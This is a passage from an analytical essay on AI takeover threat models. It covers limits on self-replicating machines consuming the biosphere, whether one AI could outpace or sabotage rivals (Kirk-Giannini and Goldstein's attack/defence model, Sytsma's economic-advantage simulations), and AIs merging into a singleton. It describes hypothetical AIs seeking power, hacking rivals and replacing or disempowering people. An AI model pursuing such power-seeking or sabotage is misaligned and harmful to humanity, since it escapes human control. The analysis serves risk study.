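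Experiments also take time, however fast an AI thinks. Suppose a team spends a week planning each experiment and a week waiting for cells to grow. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would cut the planning to about a minute, but it would still have to wait for the cells, so the whole project would take about half as long. If it needed a hundred experiments, each depending on the one before, it would wait nearly two years. It could save time by running many experiments at once or by simulating some of them. Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics probably disagree most about how much time it could save.

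An AI would also have trouble keeping its organisms working for it. Cells that work for the AI use energy they could have used to grow, so a mutant that stopped working might multiply faster. If the mutants doubled 10 per cent faster, their number relative to the working cells would grow 32-fold by the time the working cells had doubled 50 times. An AI could design its organisms to copy their DNA more accurately or to die if they stopped working, but it would have more parts to get right.

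### Would molecular machines be better than cells?

The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines could not work. Any "fingers" small enough to move atoms would be made of atoms themselves, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that ribosomes work without fingers. Smalley answered that ribosomes need water, which limits what they can make. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using ribosomes to build the first tools, and those tools to build better ones. This might get past the limit, but it is a research plan rather than a design.

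Heat is another difficulty, because at this scale it constantly jostles every part of a machine. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, estimates that even a basic self-copying machine would need about 70 million atoms. If it misplaced one atom in a million, each copy would have about 70 mistakes. Higher temperatures would make errors more common. Freitas cites Drexler's calculation that a tiny force sensor would give a wrong reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature and 3 per cent at about 230°C.

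Cells face the same noise and have had billions of years to adapt to it. Freitas expects that early molecular machines would probably not be much more energy-efficient than natural enzymes. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that biology is a long way from the limits of strength and speed, as steel and aeroplanes show, but steel and aeroplanes don't have to copy themselves. There is much less evidence that a machine could copy itself better than a cell does, using whatever materials were in a field. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient this kind of manufacturing could become.

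### Fifty-nine doublings

If an AI did make something that could copy itself in the wild, simple arithmetic suggests that it could spread very quickly. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or 5.5 × 10¹⁷ grams. If one gram of carbon in the form of replicators doubled every day, it would match this after

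log₂(5.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 59 doublings

which is about two months. Freitas uses a higher figure of 1,100 billion tonnes, but that adds only a day.

After 30 days, the replicators would contain only about 1,000 tonnes of carbon, so there would be little to see. On the last day, though, they would have to add about 275 billion tonnes. On Freitas's figures, all photosynthetic organisms on Earth fix about 120 billion tonnes of carbon a year, so the replicators would have to add carbon about 800 times as fast.

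Sunlight would limit how fast replicators could multiply. Organisms use about 38 million joules to fix a kilogram of carbon, so the last doubling would need about 10²² joules, or around 70 per cent of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a day. Replicators that covered the whole planet and stored 5 per cent of that sunlight, which would be very good for a plant, would need about two weeks for the last doubling.

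Self-copying molecular machines could also run out of nutrients. Freitas compares the elements some proposed machines need with those available in living things and rocks. Sulphur is the scarcest, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. A better design might need less sulphur, but it could still be limited by a shortage of something else, as plankton in the open ocean are limited by a shortage of iron.

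Replicators that ate living things instead of growing on sunlight would have plenty of energy, but they would have to get rid of the heat they produced. Freitas assumes that they release about 100 million joules for every kilogram they build. They would have to spread their consumption of all living matter over about 20 months to keep the Earth from warming by more than about 4°C. If the limit were instead an average temperature of 27°C, a machine able to copy itself in 100 seconds would reach it when its population was only 0.001 per cent of all living matter. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

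Geography would slow replicators down further. Wind would take about a month to carry them from a single place to the whole planet, and a population that can grow only at its edges doesn't grow exponentially. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that real replicators would eventually wear out or get damaged.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Freitas was too cautious about radiation damage, and that the true minimum might be three hours or thirty days. Three hours would be extremely hard, judging by Freitas's heat calculation, because the machines would have to release about a thousand times less heat than he assumes, and he knew of no design that could do this. Thirty days looks more feasible, but the average surface temperature would rise above 60°C unless the machines were more efficient than he assumes.

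Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Freitas for machines that could black out the sky in less than three days while consuming the whole biosphere. Freitas treats these as separate scenarios. In one, airborne machines that live on sunlight and air could block the Sun in about two days. They would then shade each other, so their growth would stop speeding up and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Two days of growth would still be enough to starve people by shading their crops, so the limits on consuming the biosphere would not protect them.

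Freitas is optimistic mainly because he expects people to notice in time. They could detect fast replicators by their heat, and slow ones would give defenders time to respond. But he assumes constant monitoring and defenders whose molecular technology is as good as the attacker's. An AI that had invented replicators first might face no such defenders.

### Using, replacing or ignoring living things

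While people can do things that machines can't, an AI would find it easier to use them than to replace them. They already exist, they know how to run the world's factories and mines, and most of them will work for money. An AI that depended on them would have a reason to keep them alive and fairly cooperative. Any AI that took control in the next few years would probably depend on people in this way.

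As robots improve, replacing people with them becomes more economical, partly because people need so much land. A person runs on about 100 watts of food. Binder's robot uses about 1,000 watts, plus about 400 for the computers that control it. But crops are much worse than solar panels at capturing sunlight. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, crops that turned a generous 1 per cent of it into food would need 50 square metres to feed one person. Binder's panels would need about 35 square metres to run the robot, which could work all day and night. A person working eight hours a day would need about four times as much land per hour of work as the robot.

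Other organisms could stay useful for longer. Yeast and bacteria make complicated chemicals from sugar at ordinary temperatures, and an AI would have no reason to replace them until it had something better. A forest is more vulnerable, because such an AI might value it mainly for the sunlight that falls on it.

An AI would lose least by ignoring living things when they have nothing it wants, or when clearing them would take more resources than the site is worth. Bacteria that live in rock kilometres underground would probably be safe. People in a remote valley might be safe too, while the AI had better places to build. But they wouldn't be safe for long if the AI's economy kept growing on Earth. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, solar power would have to grow from 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now, to about 6,000 terawatts to cover all the land on the planet, which takes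 between eight and nine doublings. Shortages of materials such as copper and tin might slow this growth, but at one doubling a year, no remote valleys would be left within a decade unless the AI had some reason to spare them.

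## Would one AI get far enough ahead of its rivals?

An AI with a lead over its rivals could turn it into a decisive strategic advantage by improving itself faster than they can follow, by sabotaging them, or by building a much larger economy. Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain such an advantage. People who hold this view usually imagine the winner as a state or company that controls its AI, but a lead would be just as useful to an AI that nobody controlled. At the end of 2026, the leading developers seem to be no more than a few months apart, so a lot depends on how much an AI could do in that time.

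### Yudkowsky and Hanson

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of runaway self-improvement to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would cause an "intelligence explosion". In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether such an explosion was more likely to happen inside one machine or across a whole economy.

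Yudkowsky expected a single AI, possibly built by a small team, to overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours, because each improvement to its own design would make it better at finding the next one. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, where each atom that split caused, on average, about 1.0006 others to split. That excess over 1 was enough to double the reaction every two minutes. He also argued that a small change in brain design had made an enormous difference in what humans could do. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans have spread over the whole planet and gone to the Moon.

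Hanson thought one project was very unlikely to outgrow everyone else combined. Farming and industry had both made the world economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory had taken over the world, because others copied the new methods and traded with those who used them. He expected minds to depend on a huge number of small improvements and a lot of detailed knowledge, which no team could collect by itself. He thought an AI economy might double every few weeks, but that many AIs and companies would share the growth.

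Later developments give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several rich companies are building AI at about the same pace, and ideas spread quickly between them, as Hanson expected. But the same general learning methods work for chess, chemistry and conversation with little hand-written knowledge, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. We can't tell from either observation how quickly AI will improve once it does most of the research itself.

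### When self-improvement widens a lead

Suppose that two AIs improve along the same path, but one started three months before the other. If capability doubles at regular intervals, the leader's advantage is

capability of leader ÷ capability of follower = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

An AI with a three-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. A lead of a few months is therefore decisive only if the doubling time is much shorter than the lead. Nobody has a good way to measure capability on a scale like this, but the comparison between the lead and the doubling time still matters.

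The returns to improvement matter too. Let C be an AI's capability and suppose it improves at the rate

dC/dt = a × C^r

where a is a constant. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially and the ratio between the two AIs never changes. If r is below 1, each gain helps less with the next, and the follower catches up in relative terms. With r at 1/2, for example, capability grows roughly with the square of time. The leader is four times as capable when the follower has been improving for three months, but only about 1.6 times as capable after a year and 1.1 times after five years.

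If r is above 1, the leader's advantage grows. With r at 2, the equation gives each AI infinite capability on a particular date, which is impossible, but it shows how the gap widens before then. When the follower is twelve months from its date and the leader is nine months from its own, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable. Eight months later, the leader is four times as capable.

A lead can also become decisive if progress suddenly speeds up late in the race. In an example from Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, at which point progress speeds up and it becomes strongly superintelligent in another three months. A project with a six-month lead would then have a superintelligence three months before its nearest rival reached the speed-up.

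Current methods would slow an AI's efforts to improve itself. Developers have to multiply the computing power they use for each equal reduction in a model's prediction errors, which suggests diminishing returns. Training a large model can also take months, so an AI that designed its successor in an hour would still have to wait for it to be trained. An AI could improve the software around a model much faster, or perhaps find a way to learn without training a new model. These possibilities make a very short doubling time hard to rule out, but the evidence so far doesn't point to one.

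### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but this hasn't clearly made their models improve faster. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. According to Decrypt, a technology news site, the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed an unusually high score for one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

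People still do a lot of the work. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, says that AI made 91.3 per cent of DeepMind's code changes as of September. But only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions.

Writing code faster also speeds up only part of a project. If coding takes 40 per cent of the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project takes 64 per cent as long, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

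DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed the following month. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they came out. Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process could run without people, and said people would keep overseeing it.

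Both accounts could be true. AI could be doing a lot of useful work while progress stays steady, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The October report also came out before most of the Gemini 4 models. Still, a measured trend is better evidence than an interview remark by someone whose company sells the models.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right, the company would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without AI assistance. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. As Salvaggio points out, Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence from the published version, supposedly because it might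 help competitors.

Making two years' progress in one year would matter most if only one company could do it. If a company starts three months ahead of a rival and then improves twice as fast, after a year it will be ahead by 15 months of the rival's progress. If both companies speed up equally, they stay three months apart, although each month then contains more progress. In both cases, progress is far slower than doubling every week.

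### How far apart are the developers?

The leading companies' models get very similar scores on public tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives October scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 55. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53.

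Moonshot was about to make Kimi an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. A leader trying to stay ahead would therefore have to worry about far more than a few rival companies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long such models took to match earlier scores by the best closed models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, also open-weight, was 177 days behind.

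Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't see in advance. Some developers may have trained their models to do well on the public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

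Hacking is the most important skill for an AI trying to sabotage its rivals. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for two recent models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

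These figures leave out unreleased models, so the real leads could be larger or belong to other companies. Rivals also learn from a leader's released models, for instance by training their own models on those models' answers. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, it would lose customers but become harder to copy. The gap might therefore widen just when it mattered most, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

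### Attack, defence and lag

A leader that can't outpace its rivals might still be able to sabotage them. It could break into a competitor's computers and delete its AIs, or introduce small errors that ruin the next one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have built a simple model of when this would leave only one AI. They assume that the AIs seek power, so the model takes the first step of the expansion claim (the AI wants more) for granted and addresses the fifth (one system wins).

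The model depends on four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* (TT) runs from when an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- *Lag time* (LT) is how long after the first AI the second one begins its takeoff.
- *Attack time* (AT) is how long an AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* (DT) is how long it needs to plan and carry out a defence.

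An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has not finished its defence. The first AI can attack after TT + AT, and the second is safe after LT + TT + DT. The first AI therefore wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

A slow takeoff does not protect anyone in this model, because it delays both AIs equally. To make up for its late start, the defender must be able to defend faster than the leader can attack.

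| Lag | Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10 days | 30 days | One winner, because 30 is less than 100 |
| 90 days | 10 days | 180 days | Both survive, because 180 is more than 100 |
| 51 days | 50 days | 100 days | One winner, because 100 is less than 101 |
| 51 days | 75 days | 150 days | Both survive, because 150 is more than 126 |

The last two rows come from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein and show what happens if AIs have fewer resources. Attack and defence both take 50 per cent longer, but the lag stays the same, so it gives the leader less of an advantage.

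### Where the figure of 92 per cent comes from

Nobody knows these times, but we can put a lower limit on the chance of a single winner just by guessing which will be longest. The leader is certain to win if its attack takes less time than the lag, or less time than the defence. As an example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who is confident that the lag will be a matter of months, that attack and defence will take days, and that defence will take about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

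| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent. This figure is an example of how to use the model, not a forecast. Someone who expected an attack to take a year would get a much lower number.

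A more precise method assigns an average and a spread to each of the three times. Suppose lag, attack and defence average 15, 30 and 10 days, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three days. Lag plus defence minus attack then averages −5 days, with a standard deviation of √27, or about 5.2 days. The leader wins if the result is above zero, which happens about 17 per cent of the time.

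### Would an attack take days?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attack to be quicker than defence, mainly because of research on hacking. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one at random. The defender has only a 1 per cent chance of having fixed the flaw the attacker found. Defence does better when both sides invest more. If the defender has fixed 95 of the flaws and the attacker finds ten, the defender has a 58 per cent chance of having fixed all ten.

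A recent result suggests that even fixing a flaw can help an attacker. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, it turned them into working one-click attacks, at a cost of around $1,000 each. In this case, the attacker could be ready before the defender had finished sending out the update.

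But the model requires the attacker to disempower its rival permanently, which takes much more than breaking into the rival's system. The attacker would have to find every backup, including any on disconnected computers, and then stop the rival's developers from starting again. The developers might notice the attack and warn other companies or their government. If the attacker also had to deal with those people, the attack could easily take months, so it seems unwise to assume it would take days. With a lag of about three months, the difference between days and months could decide the outcome.

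Developers could also affect defence time by using AI to find and fix flaws before a dangerous AI exists, which would give the defender a head start. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that this work would make it harder for an AI to disempower people.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The basic model makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader can only attack or pursue its other goals, and the follower can only defend or do the same.
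2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack always succeeds against a rival that has not finished its defence, and otherwise always fails.
6. There is only one round.
7. Neither AI knows what the other has chosen to do.
8. They cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four. When the AIs can choose whether to fight, the leader compares the expected utility of attacking with that of leaving its rival alone, much like the AIs in Carlsmith's and Shulman's examples. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure would bring a substantial penalty, such as losing a trading partner or starting a long war. The follower should prepare a defence even if it has only a small chance of finishing in time, because being attacked without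 one is so bad.

Letting either AI attack or defend makes little difference to their conclusions. A follower that attacks first succeeds only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time, and the leader may attack it in the meantime. They still expect the leader to attack, because they think a failed attack would leave the leader about as well off as a successful defence. That is questionable, because a rival that has survived an attempt to destroy it may well retaliate.

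AIs that don't know whether they are ahead have more reason to defend. An AI that wrongly believes it is ahead could lose everything by spending its time on an attack. Today's developers don't know exactly how good one another's unreleased models are, so this uncertainty seems realistic. The uncertainty might not last if the AIs could spy on one another.

Extra rivals help too, because a single winner has to defeat all of them. If the leader had a 92 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 66 per cent chance of defeating all five. The chances would not be independent if the rivals all used the same software, since one flaw could let the leader into every system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect a variety of designs to make a single winner less likely. But more projects also mean more chances for somebody to build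 a dangerous AI.

They do not work out the last four assumptions in detail. If attacks succeeded only with some probability, relative strength would matter as well as timing. One possible formula gives the leader a chance of

C₁^m ÷ (C₁^m + C₂^m)

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that leader and follower spend on the conflict, and m measures how much an advantage counts. With twice as much computing power, the leader wins two thirds of the time if m is 1 and eight ninths of the time if m is 3. The shape of the takeoff would then matter after all, as in Bostrom's example, because it affects how strong each side is when they fight.

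The assumption that the AIs can't bargain is probably the most important. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued that states sometimes fight anyway because they have secrets and a reason to bluff, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on his explanation and think both problems would affect AIs, since a leading AI that had accepted concessions could still gain by attacking later. If the AIs could make a deal that held, several would be more likely to survive.

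Allowing only one round also makes a quick, final result more likely in the model. With more rounds, a follower that survived the first attack could repair the damage and learn from it, but the leader could also try again. The model shows how a short lead could be enough for one AI to win, but its estimate of how likely this is depends heavily on our assumptions.

### Winning by growing faster

An AI or a country might not need to attack anyone if its economy became large enough. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI would keep growing by itself. A leader has a *decisive economic advantage* when its lead keeps growing in this way and the follower can't restore the balance in any useful amount of time without a large outside shock. This gives the leader the resources to dominate, but not necessarily the ability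 or the wish to do so.

The model has two blocs of countries, and tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. Call the first advantage x and the second z, both measured as logarithms. Once the initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, they change at these rates:

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

The numbers λₓ and λ_z are negative if advantages tend to fade, for example because the follower copies the leader. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. If λₓ and λ_z are both negative, the lead grows when

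βρ > λₓλ_z

For example, suppose λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2, so each advantage would fade by about a fifth a year without the feedback between them. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the 0.04 we get by multiplying λₓ and λ_z, and the lead disappears. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though the AI isn't improving itself. If λₓ is positive, better AI directly speeds up further improvement, as in an intelligence explosion, and the lead always grows.

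A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first by limiting how widely it can use its AI. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware than the follower can afford, so the shortage then protects its lead.

### Half of the simulations end in a hundredfold gap

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, choosing most of the numbers at random from wide ranges. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts, with investment that responds either quickly or slowly:

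| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made the gap larger but had little effect on whether the lead grew. Not every growing lead became large. In the runs where the gap stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

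About half of the 4,000 runs (2,024) reached a hundredfold gap, largely because of how Sytsma chose λₓ. The values were drawn evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so about 2,500 runs had a positive λₓ, which amounts to assuming that better AI makes a lead in AI grow by itself. Of those runs, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap, or nearly four in five, compared with about one in eighteen of the rest.

We therefore can't use the simulations to estimate how likely a decisive advantage is. They do show that the likelihood depends mostly on whether AI progress reinforces itself faster than rivals can copy it. Self-reinforcing progress isn't strictly necessary, though. In 80 of the other 82 runs, the leader gained a decisive advantage by reinvesting its income in hardware.

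Dominance also took a long time. The runs with self-reinforcing AI progress took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others generally took longer. That is slower than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours and would give a follower time to respond.

Sytsma tested two kinds of response, both beginning when the leader's income was already five times the follower's. The more effective kind restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and made it harder to turn income into hardware. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6.2 per cent of the runs with it. The other kind tried to stop the leader's AI from spreading to other countries, and prevented the gap in 14.5 and 0.6 per cent of runs respectively. Earlier responses worked better, particularly when progress was self-reinforcing, but even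 a strong early response succeeded in only about a quarter of those runs.

The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, and that people can use it reliably and keep control of it. The winner in the model is therefore a bloc of countries rather than an AI. For an AI to become a singleton in this way, it would also have to take over the leading bloc, or people would have to hand it control.

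### Can rivals keep up together?

A leader cannot pull away from rivals that grow just as fast, even if its own growth is very fast. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double every year. If two such economies start at the same size but one begins doubling six months before the other, the first stays about 41 per cent larger. If the follower instead keeps growing at 3 per cent a year, the leader is 100 times as large after about seven years. To get far ahead, a leader therefore needs a way to stop its rivals from automating too, such as control over the supply of chips.

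Sytsma's two-bloc model also leaves out alliances. If a leader has 30 per cent of the world's output and seven rivals have 10 per cent each, the leader produces three times as much as any one rival but less than half as much as all of them together. The rivals have a strong reason to cooperate against it, much as European states repeatedly did when one of them was becoming too powerful.

But they would have to act quickly. If the leader's economy doubled every year while theirs grew by 25 per cent, the leader's would be larger than all seven combined in less than two years.

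## Could many AIs become one, and would one stay whole?

Several AIs that cannot defeat one another might agree to unite, and a single AI that wins control might break up as it spreads. Both outcomes depend heavily on whether one AI can check another's goals.

### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is the historical trend towards larger political organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend continues, the last step is a single political order.

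But the trend has sometimes reversed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. States have also often united out of fear of their neighbours, and a world state would have no neighbours.

Bostrom also expects better surveillance technology, including reliable lie detection, to make it easier to enforce rules across the whole world. It might even let a singleton stop every internal challenge and last forever. Cryptography could have the opposite effect, because it lets people hide what they are doing from a central authority.

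Support for a singleton could grow as the problems that only a singleton can solve, such as arms races, get worse. A disaster might speed this up, just as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But neither body could force a great power to obey it, so the need for a world government is not enough to produce one. AIs might succeed where states failed if they could make unbreakable agreements.

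### Shared values and shared rules

Shared values could produce the kind of singleton Bostrom describes, one without a government, but equally intelligent AIs may want different things. Having the same kind of goal may not help either, since two AIs that each want to be in charge have a strong reason to fight.

A moral code could also spread because its followers benefit from it. In Bostrom's example, agents that follow the code must favour others that follow it. Suppose that following the code uses up 3 units of an AI's resources a year, and that the favours would bring in 6 units if everyone else followed it too. An AI then gains by joining once more than half of the others have joined, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. Below the halfway point, members would do better by leaving. If the code gave enough guidance about what to do, its followers could end up acting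 as a single agent. The code also needs some way to catch agents that only pretend to follow it.

### How two AIs could merge

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggests a more direct route: AIs could build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, check it together, and hand over everything they own to it. This would avoid the problems companies face when they cooperate. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, while those that merge still have managers and employees with interests of their own. Dai thinks any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton this way.

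Imagine that one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and that both value resources in proportion to their amount. If they fight, the paperclip AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but the war will destroy a fifth of all resources. On average, the paperclip AI would get 72 per cent of the original resources and the staple AI 8 per cent. Any deal that gives the staple AI between 8 and 28 per cent is therefore better for both than war. They might agree on 18 per cent, which gives each AI half of the resources that war would have destroyed, on top of what it could expect from fighting.

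They can't get this result by averaging their utility functions. If the agreed weights make a kilogram of metal worth slightly more as paperclips, the merged AI will turn all of it into paperclips. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, describes a similar problem in which two AIs each need at least 60 per cent of the universe to achieve their goals. A merged AI could achieve only one of the goals, so it would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The other AI would foresee this and refuse to merge.

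One solution is for the AIs to toss a weighted coin before building the new AI, giving the staple AI an 18 per cent chance of choosing the new AI's goal. This works only if the loser can't back out. The AIs could also write the agreed division of resources into the new AI's goal.

Differences in belief also cause trouble. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe. The contents are worth 3 units to each of them, and trying a combination costs 2. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own, because the expected gain of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than the cost. An AI with the average of their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance. An attempt would then be worth only 1.35, so it would leave the safe alone.

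In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out how an agent should serve people who disagree like this. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each of them expects 27, compared with the 20 they would each get from sharing it.

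The robot can't do this by maximising a sum with fixed weights, because the colour makes no difference to how much either of them values cake. Critch and Russell prove that the weights must shift towards whoever predicted better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. An AI that began as a merger of equals could therefore end up working almost entirely for one side's goal.

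### What could prevent a merger

Each AI has to be sure what goals the new one will have. Dai expects this to be easier than checking an existing AI, because both sides can inspect the new one as they build it. That may be true of a program with its goal written out in code, but it isn't true of today's models because, as Salib points out, the goals a model learns are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can fully interpret.

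Minds that can't merge could instead rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party checking that they all did. Dai notes that this might not produce a singleton, because once only two blocs are left, there is no third party to check them.

Secrets can also rule out a deal. Suppose the staple AI has a secret weapon that would be useless once revealed, and privately puts its chance of winning at 40 per cent. It now expects 32 per cent of the resources from a war, while the paperclip AI still expects 72 per cent. These shares add up to 104 per cent, so no division can give both AIs as much as they expect from war.

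AIs of very different strength might still merge, but the difference changes the terms. *Paths to singleton*, a blog post, describes an AI that has 30 per cent of a pair's combined resources. It might surrender if the stronger AI agreed to spend between nothing and 30 per cent of those resources on the weaker AI's goals. A much stronger AI could offer very little, or threaten conquest to extort cooperation without merging. The weaker AI might get better terms by arranging for its hardware to become useless if anyone seized it.

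AIs that can't agree on a joint goal might still agree on an enforcer. In a comment under the post, its author suggests that they could design a system that could take over any of them but does nothing except enforce their agreement. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how human decision-makers could similarly give an AI a constitution to enforce. Such an enforcer could be a singleton with no goal of expanding, but the AIs under it could still divide everything else among themselves.

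Any of these deals might be bad for people. A merged AI would serve the goals of the AIs that formed it. It would consider people's interests only if one of those AIs cared about them, or if people had something to bargain with. Anyone relying on rival AIs to keep each other in check would lose that protection.

### Would copies stay loyal?

However a singleton came about, it would have to run a very large territory. Bostrom notes that some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, which could waste more than they saved. In a comment on Dai (2019), *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains that coordination costs already limit how big a company can get, because they grow faster than the number of people. Going from ten people to a thousand, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to nearly 500,000.

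AIs may avoid much of this because they can copy themselves. Roman emperors had to rely on generals in distant provinces, some of whom marched on Rome and took the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. Dai argues that copies of one AI could run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now, even if the AI has no explicit utility function.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They list foreign intervention, ageing and death among the things that have made human institutions unstable. An AI need not age, and a singleton would face no foreign powers.

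Storing the goals is the easy part. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year, an AI could keep three copies and correct any bit that differed from the other two. An error would then survive only if the same bit went wrong in two copies in the same year, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion.

But copies with identical goals can still be rivals. Salib points out that training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so an AI trained to bend metal might learn to want to bend as much as it can itself. Its copy would want the same, and they would compete for metal. The OpenAI agents that shared a message board suggest that this isn't inevitable, since some of them gave up their own environments to help others, though they may have had little to compete for.

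Copies also change as they learn. An AI could regularly compare each copy with the original and delete any that differed, but then its copies could never learn anything that changed their parameters. It could instead let them keep notes and periodically restart them from the original. That would limit drift, although two copies with years of different notes might still behave differently.

### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

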